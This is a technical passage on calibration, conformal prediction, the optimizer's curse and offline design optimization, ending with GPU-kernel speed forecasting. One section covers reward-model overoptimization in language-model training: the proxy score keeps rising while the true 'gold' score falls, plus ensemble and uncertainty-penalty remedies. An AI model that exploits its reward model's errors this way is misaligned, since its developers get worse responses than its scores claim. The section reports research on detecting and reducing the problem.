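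## What calibration guarantees for decisions and what it does not

Suppose a system's forecasts are strictly calibrated, meaning that among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. A decision maker who knows only the forecast can then do no better than to act as if it were true, and can calculate the average loss in advance. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove both results in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, and Simeone gives a short version of the proof.

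Both guarantees hold on average over many cases, so they do not show that any particular decision was a good one. A system can meet them even if its forecasts do not separate dangerous cases from safe ones.

### Why it is best to act on a calibrated forecast

Take all the cases that receive the same forecast q. A rule that uses only the forecast cannot tell them apart, so it takes the same action a in all of them. (Choosing at random between actions would not help, because the result would be an average of their losses.) Since the forecasts are calibrated, outcome y occurs in a share q(y) of these cases, and their average loss is

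Σ q(y) ℓ(a, y), summed over the outcomes y

When forecasts are calibrated, an action's average loss across all cases with the same forecast equals the expected loss calculated from that forecast. The action with the lowest calculated loss therefore has the lowest actual average loss in those cases. This is true for every forecast, so no rule based on the forecasts has a lower average loss overall. Averaging the calculated losses over all cases gives the loss to expect before anyone sees an outcome.

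For example, suppose a calibrated system monitors 1,000 pressure vessels, and the losses are again 1 for stopping a vessel and 100 for exceeding the limit. The system gives 800 vessels a 0.2% chance of exceeding the limit and the other 200 a 3% chance. It runs the 800 at an expected loss of 0.2 each and stops the 200 at a loss of 1 each, for an average expected loss of 0.36 per vessel. The average would be 0.76 if it ran every vessel and 1 if it stopped every vessel.

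If the same system's probabilities were ten times too low, at 0.02% and 0.3%, it would run every vessel. It would predict an average loss of 0.076, but the actual average would be 0.76.

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that when payoffs are bounded, expected calibration error gives a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting miscalibrated forecasts. This limit is not very reassuring when the possible harm is very large. In the vessel example, forecasts that are wrong by one percentage point on average could misstate the expected loss from running the fleet by 1 per vessel, which is the whole cost of stopping.

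### Calibration and discrimination

The theorem compares only rules that use the same forecasts. A forecaster who gave all 1,000 vessels the fleet's average risk, 0.76%, would also be calibrated. Every vessel would keep running, and the forecaster would correctly predict an average loss of 0.76. That is more than twice the average loss with the forecasts that distinguish the two groups.

A 2026 article from a machine-learning conference, ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, illustrates the difference with an image classifier that is right half the time. A second model estimates the chance that each answer is right, and the system abstains on the images where this chance is low. The results depend on how well the second model separates right answers from wrong ones:

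| Stated chance of being right, by half of the images | Actual accuracy on each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy on images answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

The first three models are all perfectly calibrated, but abstaining doesn't help with the first because it gives no reason to skip one image over another. The fourth is badly overconfident but works as well as the third if someone sets the threshold between 70% and 90%. Finding that threshold requires labelled outcomes. The fourth model's stated confidence averages 80%, so a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted those numbers would let it answer every image, and it would be right on only half.

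Any score that ranks cases in order of their true probabilities can support the same decisions as the probabilities themselves, if there are enough labelled cases to set the thresholds. Calibration lets people set thresholds without labels, as with the vessel system's 1% threshold, which follows from the two losses alone. This is useful when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up all its patients.

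Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al.), which made calibration a standard concern in deep learning, justified it partly on the grounds that a diagnostic network should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. An ICLR Blogposts article objects that the success of such handovers depends on discrimination. It also cites evidence that label smoothing, a training method that can improve calibration, may make a network's confidence scores less useful for telling its errors from its correct predictions.

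### What the decision maker knows and the model does not

The theorem also assumes that the decision maker has no information beyond the forecast. Suppose that 2% of the 800 low-risk vessels have a leak that an operator can see but the system's sensors cannot, and that a leaking vessel has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. If the other vessels have a chance of about 0.1%, the average is still 0.2% and the forecasts are still calibrated. But an operator who sees a leak should stop the vessel, which would reduce the average loss across the 800 vessels from 0.20 to 0.12.

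This situation is common, because the usual reason for keeping a doctor or judge in charge is that they may notice something the model cannot. Hullman and colleagues point out that if the expert had nothing to add, automating the decision would usually be better, since studies have tended to find that statistical models outperform human judgement on average when new cases resemble the old ones. If the expert does have extra information, the ideal forecast would be calibrated within every combination of the expert's prediction and the model's. This is a form of multicalibration (calibration within many overlapping groups at once), and it takes much more data than ordinary calibration.

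Calibration also does not determine the right forecast for an individual case. Of the two calibrated forecasters above, one gives a certain vessel a 3% chance of exceeding the limit and the other gives it 0.76%. These forecasts would lead to opposite actions, and no calibration check could show that either was wrong. Checking the individual probability would require running the same vessel many times under identical conditions. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman notes that this is a practical problem for doctors, who may have to defend a decision about one patient. She adds that some algorithms stay calibrated, for example by adding noise to their forecasts, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, which is clearly different from making good individual decisions.

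### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without requiring the model to be right. It produces a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Fit a model to one part of the data.
2. Choose a score for how badly an outcome fits the model's forecast, such as its distance from the predicted value, or 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
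3. Compute this score for n labelled cases that the model was not trained on.
4. Find the kth smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new case, include every outcome whose score is no higher than that threshold.

The proof assumes only that the n held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, k is 90 and the probability is 90/100. A poor model still gets this coverage, but its sets will be wide.

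Exchangeability fails if conditions change, for example if a gauge drifts after calibration. Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of methods for this situation. Some give more weight to the held-out cases most like the new ones, which requires knowing how conditions have changed. Others keep adjusting the threshold as misses occur, which requires a continuing supply of outcomes.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each case

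The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the average over all cases. A method could reach 90% by covering 95% of outcomes in the safest nine-tenths of cases and only 45% in the most dangerous tenth. Conditional coverage would require 90% for every combination of features. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized", as if they had this stronger property.

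When features vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) summarizes the result that any method with such a guarantee must produce trivial prediction sets. This is because the exact features of a new case have almost certainly never occurred before. Cases very close to it could behave quite differently from all the others, and a finite dataset would probably contain none of them. A method that has to work for every possible process must therefore allow for almost any outcome.

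Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, look for weaker guarantees that are still achievable. A common one is coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as operating conditions or types of patient. This takes more data, because each group needs enough held-out cases of its own. For a one-sided limit that the next reading will exceed at most 1% of the time, each group needs at least 99. With fewer, the required rank k is larger than the number of cases n, and the limit is infinite.

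### What Bayesian prediction offers for its assumptions

After the five gauge readings, the posterior predictive distribution gives a 2.6% chance that the next one will be above 130. Conformal prediction can guarantee only that the next reading has at most a 1 in 6 chance of being higher than all five. The Bayesian forecast gets its precision from the assumption that readings are normally distributed, which five readings cannot confirm. If that assumption is wrong, the true chance may be far from 2.6%, but the 1 in 6 limit still holds.

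A Bayesian model can also give a separate forecast for each new case given its features, which the impossibility result rules out for assumption-free methods. If the model and prior are right, the stated probabilities are too, although in general only on average over parameter values drawn from the prior. The forecast also assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes, so a decision maker can use it to weigh a small chance of disaster against the loss from stopping. A 90% prediction set does not contain enough information for that calculation.

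Using the posterior predictive density as the conformal score combines the two approaches. The prediction set then contains every outcome whose density is above a threshold determined from held-out cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that these sets have valid marginal coverage even if the model is wrong, and that under technical conditions they are the best possible sets with that coverage. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) avoids setting data aside by adding the new case to the data with each candidate outcome in turn. It reweights the existing posterior draws instead of refitting the model each time.

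The combined method is a sensible default when people have useful prior knowledge but do not fully trust the model. It protects only average coverage, so if the model is wrong about a rare and dangerous kind of case, the method can still miss most of the outcomes in those cases.

### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) shows that conformal prediction is a special case of Bayesian quadrature. Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral by putting a prior on the unknown function, evaluating the function at a few points and computing a posterior for the area under it.

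Here the function is the quantile function of the loss, which gives the loss at each level t between 0 and 1, from the mildest cases to the worst. The area under this curve is the expected loss. The n observed losses are heights on the curve, but the levels at which they occur are unknown. For any continuous distribution of losses, those levels behave like n points placed uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The points divide this interval into n + 1 gaps, U₁ to Uₙ₊₁, which have a known joint distribution, the Dirichlet distribution. Each gap has an average length of 1/(n + 1).

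The curve never falls, so the loss within each gap is at most the next observed loss, and in the last gap it is at most the largest possible loss, B. Writing ℓ₍₁₎ to ℓ₍ₙ₎ for the observed losses in increasing order, the expected loss is at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B

The mean of L⁺ is (the sum of the observed losses + B)/(n + 1). Choosing the threshold so that this mean is at most α gives conformal risk control, an existing extension of conformal prediction to losses other than miscoverage. If the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, the result is split conformal prediction.

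Standard conformal methods use only this mean, so they ignore how much coverage can vary from one set of held-out cases to another. With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, there is a 46% chance that the threshold's true coverage is below 90%, and a 6% chance that it is below 85%. Snell and Griffiths instead use the whole distribution of L⁺ to find a limit that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. In this example, the threshold becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which makes the prediction sets larger.

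For the component with no failures in 20 trials, every observed loss is 0 and B is 1, so L⁺ equals the last gap. Its mean is 1/21, or 4.8%, close to the 1/22 from Laplace's rule. Its 95% limit is about 14%, the same as the exact limit on the failure rate given earlier.

Snell and Griffiths state their limit for any prior, but their priors concern the shape of the curve between the observed losses, while the levels keep the distribution they had before anyone saw the data. An engineer who was already certain that the component fails 30% of the time would still believe it after 20 successes, so the 14% limit would not hold for that engineer. The method is better understood as a way to get a cautious limit when there is no strong prior knowledge.

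### Decision calibration

The theorem about acting on forecasts requires whole distributions to be calibrated, which is usually impossible to check when there are many possible outcomes. If a system that chooses among seven skin diagnoses rounded its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it could still make 8,008 different forecasts, and each would need its own group of test cases. The number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses.

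Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition called decision calibration, which concerns only errors that affect a decision. For one decision problem, it is enough for the average forecast to match the actual frequencies within each group of cases that receive the same action. The vessel system has two actions, so it needs only two checks, one for vessels with a forecast below 1% and one for those above.

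Suppose the system forecast a risk of 0.1% for half of the 800 vessels whose true risk is 0.2%, and 0.3% for the other half. The forecasts would be correct only on average, but every vessel would still rightly keep running. Whether such errors change decisions depends on the losses. If an owner's loss from exceeding the limit were 400, the threshold would be 0.25%, and the system would needlessly stop the 400 vessels with forecasts of 0.3%.

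To cover many users at once, Zhao and colleagues require the condition to hold for every loss function with at most K actions. They prove that the number of cases needed to check or achieve it grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. Their algorithm searches for the division of the forecasts into K groups that has the largest average errors. It then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

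The recalibration algorithm was tested on photographs of skin lesions, using 500 random loss functions with three actions. Temperature scaling was applied first, so any gains were beyond what it achieved. In the example of a hospital choosing whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much higher than predicted before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, so the main gain was in knowing the loss in advance. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, recalibration still brought predicted and actual losses closer, but the benefit was smaller.

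Another limitation is that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, although it does not need many samples, as *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm searches for the worst division by gradient descent, which is practical but may not find it.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Many forecasts are not even decision calibrated. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out what a cautious decision maker should do when only some calibration properties hold. The decision maker finds the lowest average utility each decision rule could have under any pattern of true frequencies consistent with those properties, then picks the rule for which this minimum is highest.

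If nothing is known about the forecasts, the best rule ignores them and takes the safest action. The best rule changes abruptly once the forecasts are decision calibrated for the problem at hand, rather than relying on them more and more as further properties are added. It then acts on the forecasts as if they were true, and stronger calibration does not change it. Anyone who commissions a forecasting system therefore has good reason to ask for decision calibration.

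Suppose the forecasts have only the weaker property of being right on average within bins, and one bin covers all vessels with forecasts from 0 to 2%, with an average of 0.8%. The cautious rule acts on the bin's average, so it would keep running a vessel with a forecast of 1.5%, even though the threshold for stopping is 1%. We cannot infer from this property that vessels with higher forecasts in the bin are at higher risk. The rule protects average utility under the worst pattern compatible with the property, which is different from being careful with each vessel.

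Kiyani and colleagues tested another weak property, that forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Networks with a linear last layer have this property if training on squared error has converged. In one test, the decision was how much capacity to provide for a bicycle-sharing scheme. Under ordinary conditions, acting directly on the forecasts gave an average utility of 0.474 and the cautious rule gave 0.463. Under the conditions worst for acting directly, the figures were 0.393 and 0.412. A test on house prices showed a similar pattern. Caution slightly reduced utility under ordinary conditions and slightly increased it under the worst-case conditions, which preserved the assumed property. The theory also assumes a finite number of actions and a decision maker who cares only about expected utility.

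### Guarantees for each chosen action

Choosing the action with the best worst case over a prediction set, as described earlier, limits how often results fall below that worst case. With a 95% conformal set, the limit is 5% of cases averaged over all actions, so the rate for a single action can be much higher. For example, if 98% of patients get a standard treatment whose results fall below the worst case 4% of the time, and 2% get surgery whose results do so half the time, the overall rate is 4.9%, which is within the limit.

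Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, give a method whose guarantee holds separately for each action. The method uses a different threshold for each action and fits all the thresholds together, because the thresholds determine the prediction sets, the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine which cases count toward each threshold. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any underlying model, as long as the cases are exchangeable and the number of actions is finite.

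In a test on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four actions, only this method kept the miss rate within 5% for every action. It also made fewer critical errors, in which a vulnerable patient gets a high-risk action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never chose it. Its worst-case utility was slightly lower than that of the best method with only an average guarantee.

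The prediction sets in this test contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, compared with 3.25 for that other method, so both met their guarantees mostly by including most of the diagnoses. Rare actions are especially difficult. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on coverage, but with 2,000 held-out cases and an action taken 2.72% of the time, that limit would be above 100%, so the sets for such an action could be much wider than necessary. A guarantee for everyone who gets surgery is still an average over those patients.

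### Doubts about prediction sets as decision support

These results assume that a computer applies the best rule to the prediction set. When a person uses the set, the best rule is often unclear. A calibrated probability can go straight into an expected-loss calculation, but a set does not show which of its members are more probable. Hullman and colleagues argue that, as a result, there is no single correct way to use a set to minimize expected loss.

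In one example, three possible conditions, A, B and C, have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set contains B and C. A doctor who keeps the prior odds of B to C would give B a probability of 63% and C 32%, while one who treats them as equally likely would give each 50%. Neither is correct in general, because the right probabilities depend on how often this set appears with each condition, which doctors rarely know.

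The measured benefits for human decisions have also been small. In one image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues cite, prediction sets helped most on unfamiliar kinds of images, but even there people were only 4 percentage points more accurate with them than with a simple list of the model's top predictions. Sets can still be useful, because a large set indicates uncertainty. Clinicians have described using sets to check whether they can rule out a dangerous condition, and sets might also lead people to consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed.

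Another of their doubts is that sets do not indicate how far the forecast for a particular case may be from the truth, and neither do recalibrated probabilities. Both therefore give little guidance on whether to act now or gather more information. A Bayesian posterior can guide that decision if the model is sound, because one can use it to calculate what more data would be worth, as with the ten extra component trials.

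## How searching for the best option exploits surrogate errors

A surrogate model is a fast, learned approximation of a process that is expensive, slow or dangerous to observe. Engineers often use one to predict how well each of many designs would work, then build the design with the highest prediction. A good score on held-out cases is weak evidence that this prediction is accurate, because the score measures errors on typical cases, while the search picks a design whose prediction is unusually high. The prediction may be high because the design is good or because the model overestimates it.

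### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate should disappoint on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

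Real options differ in value, which reduces the disappointment, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. When the three true values are one error standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, instead of the 0.22 first reported. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the best option is chosen 92% of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.21.

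Suppose there are 100 options with true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds an independent standard normal error. The estimates then have variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the variance of the estimates, so on average each accounts for half of the highest estimate, and the true value of the option with that estimate averages only about 1.8. That option is overestimated with probability 100/101, compared with 1/2 for an option chosen before seeing the estimates.

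Picking the winner is still the right choice. A random pick would be worth 0 on average, and someone who could see the true values would get 2.5. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the decisions may be fine and that the mistake is to believe the estimates that come with them. A company that budgets for 3.5 and receives 1.8 has a problem even if no other option would have done better.

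### Correcting the winner's estimate

To correct this bias, Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as data about an unknown value, put a prior on the values, and rank the options by posterior mean. In the example, the prior is the standard normal distribution from which the values were drawn, and the posterior mean is half the estimate. The winner's posterior mean and true value both average 1.8, so the bias is gone.

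This works because the posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, so among all options with a posterior mean of 1.8, the average true value is 1.8. The raw estimates are unbiased in a different sense, given the true value, which means that repeated estimates of the same option would average out to its true value. A decision maker sees the estimates and not the true values, so only the first property is useful when choosing. That property is a form of calibration, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean preserves it because the choice depends only on data that the posterior already takes into account.

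Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, but when some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the decision. With the same prior, an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 1.6, while an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 has a posterior mean of 0.6. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, made up a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. Nine others each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the correctly labeled box holds.

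The correction depends on the prior. Suppose the analyst halves the estimates, but the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the assumed 1. The winner's estimate then averages 2.8 and its true value averages 0.56. Halving the estimate gives 1.4, which is still too high but much closer than the raw estimate. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2, the winner's estimate averages 5.6 and its true value averages 4.5. Halving the estimate gives 2.8, which is further from the true value than the raw estimate.

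With many options, much of the prior can be estimated from the data. If the errors have a known variance of 1 and the 100 estimates have a variance of about 2, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian models do this calculation along with the rest of the inference. Smith and Winkler used them, as did Gelman's 2007 paper. The analyst still has to find out how noisy the estimates are, for example by repeating measurements. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) constructs confidence intervals and median-unbiased estimates without a prior. These remain valid given which option won, and can be used, for example, to report the effect of the best policy in a randomized trial.

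### When the search can leave the data

In the 100-option example, searching more options always raises the winner's average true value, although it also widens the gap between that value and the winner's estimate. With 10,000 options, the estimate would average 5.4 and the true value 2.7.

That depends on every option having equally large errors. A surrogate's errors are usually larger for designs unlike those it was fitted on. Suppose an engineer adds 100 unfamiliar designs whose true values are just as good on average but whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The winner almost always comes from the unfamiliar group. Its estimate averages about 7.9 and its true value about 0.8, because only a tenth of the variance in that group's estimates comes from the true values. Doubling the number of options has more than doubled the winner's estimate and cut its true value by more than half.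 An engineer who ranked by posterior mean would divide the unfamiliar estimates by ten, mostly choose a familiar design, and still get a true value of about 1.8.

Unfamiliar designs are also often worse on average. A random change to a working protein is much more likely to harm it than to improve it. If the unfamiliar designs have an average value of −2 and the surrogate's errors stay the same, the one with the highest estimate has, on average, an estimate of 5.9 and a true value of −1.2. Its estimate would usually be higher than that of every familiar design, but it would be worse on average than a familiar design picked at random.

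A search over continuous designs is more likely to exploit surrogate errors than a search over a list. It can keep adjusting a design for as long as the predicted value rises, and in a space with dozens of dimensions nearly all possible designs are far from any data. How much this matters depends on how the surrogate extrapolates. The mean forecast of a Gaussian process with the kernel given earlier returns to its prior mean far from the data, so distant designs don't look attractive. An ordinary neural network has no such tendency and may predict very high values there.

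### Choosing a design from a fixed dataset

Offline model-based optimization is the version of this problem in which nobody can test new designs during the search. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect past designs x and their measured scores y.
2. Fit a neural network f̂(x) to the scores by minimizing the average squared error.
3. Start from a good design in the data and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases f̂(x).
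4. Build the design where the search stops.

*Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), calls the typical failure "objective hacking", in which the search ends at a design that scores well only because the network is wrong there. The review contrasts offline optimization with online optimization, where one can measure new designs during the search. Online methods, such as Bayesian optimization, deliberately try some designs with uncertain scores, because a measurement will correct any overestimate. Offline methods tend to avoid such designs, because an overestimate would go uncorrected until someone had built the result. Both kinds of method therefore need a good measure of epistemic uncertainty.

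Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed changing step 2 so that the network underestimates the designs a search would find. During training, they run 50 steps of uphill search from designs in the data, using the network as it currently stands. They then train the network to lower its predictions at the designs this search reaches and to raise them on the data:

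loss = ½ E_data[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α (E_search[f̂(x)] − E_data[f̂(x)])

The first term is ordinary squared error, and α sets how strongly the second counts. If the network could set each prediction independently, and one held the searched designs fixed, the minimum would be at

f̂(x) = y − α (s(x)/d(x) − 1)

where s(x) is how often the search reaches design x and d(x) is how often x appears in the data. With α = 0.5, a design that the search reaches three times as often as the data contain it would lose 1 from its prediction. A design the search reaches half as often would gain 0.25. The predictions are therefore deliberately miscalibrated, and nobody should read them as forecasts of a design's score.

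After training, the final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training has lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true function is smooth and that the network behaves like a simplified mathematical model of a neural network. If α is too large, the search never leaves the data, so they set α indirectly, by limiting how far predictions for searched designs may exceed those for the data.

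The method was the best, or within one standard deviation of the best, on four of seven tasks, which included designing robot bodies, superconductors and DNA sequences. Its average normalized score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the next-best method, uphill search on the average prediction of an ensemble of networks. The clearest case of a search making things worse was Ant Morphology, where the task is to choose 60 numbers that describe a four-legged robot. The best design in the data scored 0.565, but uphill search on a single ordinary network ended at 0.293. Uphill search reached 0.445 with the ensemble's average prediction and 0.479 with its lowest, both still below the best design in the data.

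On other tasks, ordinary search did well. It scored 0.518 on superconductors, where the best design in the data scored 0.399, and it beat the conservative model on one of the DNA tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs and received the score of its best one, so the other 127 could be bad without lowering the score. This overstates how well any of the methods would do for someone who could build only one design. In three of the seven tasks, the "true" score itself came from a learned model.

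Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that the conservative penalty covers only designs within a few uphill steps of the data, a small part of the region where the network may be wrong. They instead penalize a network if small changes to its weights would greatly change its average prediction. They reason that if a small change to the weights would make the fitted network match the true function, a network with stable predictions can't be far wrong. They add the penalty to existing methods and report improvements of up to 9.6%.

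### Where a surrogate has to be accurate

A search can fail even when its model has high average accuracy. If a lock has a million combinations and only one opens it, a model that predicts "stays shut" for all of them is right about 999,999 but doesn't help find the one that works.

A lock is hard to open even for someone who can try combinations, but, more surprisingly, some problems that are easy when one can query the true function become hard when one has only examples. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such problems, from work by Eric Balkanski, Yaron Singer and others. One is maximum coverage, which means choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. A simple greedy method, which keeps adding the set that contributes the most new items, always covers at least 63% of the maximum.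 One can also learn, from a reasonable number of examples, a model that predicts the coverage of most choices well. Yet no method that uses only such examples can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum. Similarly, certain convex functions with values between 0 and 1 are easy to minimize by querying and easy to learn on average, but no method can guarantee, from a reasonable number of examples, a solution whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum. In each case the best solution depends on a hidden grouping of the variables that the examples almost never reveal.

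Qian and colleagues then prove that, for greedy search, local search and gradient descent on suitable problems, a surrogate leads to a solution of guaranteed quality if it is accurate on the solutions the optimizer examines during its search, even if it is wrong everywhere else. This explains why methods such as the conservative models concentrate on the designs a search would reach. However, if the data include no past designs near the optimizer's path, there may be no way to make the surrogate accurate there.

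Their own method builds sequences of gradually improving designs from the dataset, favoring steps that an uncertainty-aware surrogate supports. It trains a generative model on whole sequences and uses that model to propose new designs. On five tasks from the benchmark collection that Trabucco and colleagues used, the method's average rank of 3.1 was the best of 25 methods, though that average also means it was often not the best on a given task.

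### Reward models as surrogates for human judgement

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, and developers fit it to people's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then use training to search for a language model whose responses have high predicted ratings.

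In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this search gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimized responses against a proxy, and recorded the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

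They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so best-of-100 is the 100-option problem from the start of this section. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To compare the two, they measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

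best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Best-of-n moves away from the original model slowly, because its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the peak were at a divergence of 4, it would take about 150 samples to reach it and about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model. Larger proxies and more comparison data delayed the peak and raised it. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers commonly add, had much the same effect in these experiments as stopping earlier.

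The fall in the gold score is more informative than the gap between the two scores. If the proxy's errors were like those in the 100-option example, the gap would widen with n but the gold score would never fall. The fall suggests that the proxy's errors are larger, or more one-sided, among the unusual responses that strong optimization finds, as with the unfamiliar designs above.

Combining several reward models recovers part of the loss. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with ensembles of proxies, ranking responses by the lowest score in the ensemble or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This nearly eliminated the fall in the gold score with best-of-n sampling and reduced it with reinforcement learning, where adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the fall. Adam Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a single reward model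 an approximate posterior by using a Laplace approximation over a small set of added weights. Subtracting a penalty for the posterior's uncertainty also reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

Neither approach detects an error that all plausible models share. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models, because the members sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training, presumably because their errors were less similar.

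Suppose that, in the 100-option example, five models each have an error variance of 1, half of which is common to all five. Averaging them reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and the true value of the winner rises from 1.8 to 2.0. But the disagreement between the models reflects only the half that they do not share. An analyst who took it for the whole error would put the error variance of the average at 0.1, correct the winning estimate only slightly, and expect a value of 2.9. Adding more models would not fix this. If the people who supplied the comparisons tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, every reward model fitted to those comparisons would learn the same preference, and a posterior over the models' weights would be narrow around it.

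### Language models as forecasters of program speed

A language model can also serve as the surrogate. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the speed of GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation in deep learning. Automated searches for faster kernels can generate candidates about ten times as quickly as they can compile and time them. A search could use a surrogate that predicts speed from the code to select which candidates to time.

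Each model gave probabilities for eight ranges of speed relative to a reference kernel. The test set had 480 kernels from six tasks. Khan and colleagues ranked the kernels by expected speedup, looked at the top 1% to 50% of the ranking, and recorded how close the fastest kernel in that portion came to the fastest overall. Gemini-3 Flash recovered 93% of the best speedup, GPT-OSS-120B 87%, GPT-OSS-20B 83% and DeepSeek-V4 80%. All four were badly calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.62, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.40 in the same order, so the models that were better at finding fast kernels had worse calibration. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show again that calibration and discrimination are separate properties.

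Khan and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on other kernels with known speeds. They rewarded one version only for naming the correct range and gave another an additional reward based on the Brier score of its probabilities. To see whether confidence was a useful guide, they grouped forecasts by stated confidence and checked whether the average error fell from each group to the next more confident one. Their measure is 0 if the error always falls as confidence rises and 1 if it always rises.

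| Reward in training | Confidence–error measure (0 is best) | Change in calibration error | Change in forecast error | Change in speedup recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| Correct range only | 0.52 | −0.03 | +0.12 | −1.3 points |
| Correct range and Brier score | 0.05 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +2.1 points |

Training for correctness alone made the model's confidence a worse guide to error, and it assigned high confidence to some forecasts that were far off. This is expected, because a model that assigns its most probable range a 40% chance of being right earns the same average reward whether it reports 40% or 99%, so training doesn't discourage the higher figure. Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, overstating confidence lowers the average reward.

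Despite the improvement, the typical distance between the predicted and measured speedup grew under every reward, including a third one based on the continuous ranked probability score. Before training, this distance was 0.64 times the reference speed. The changes in speedup recovered were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of nearly four points for the original model.

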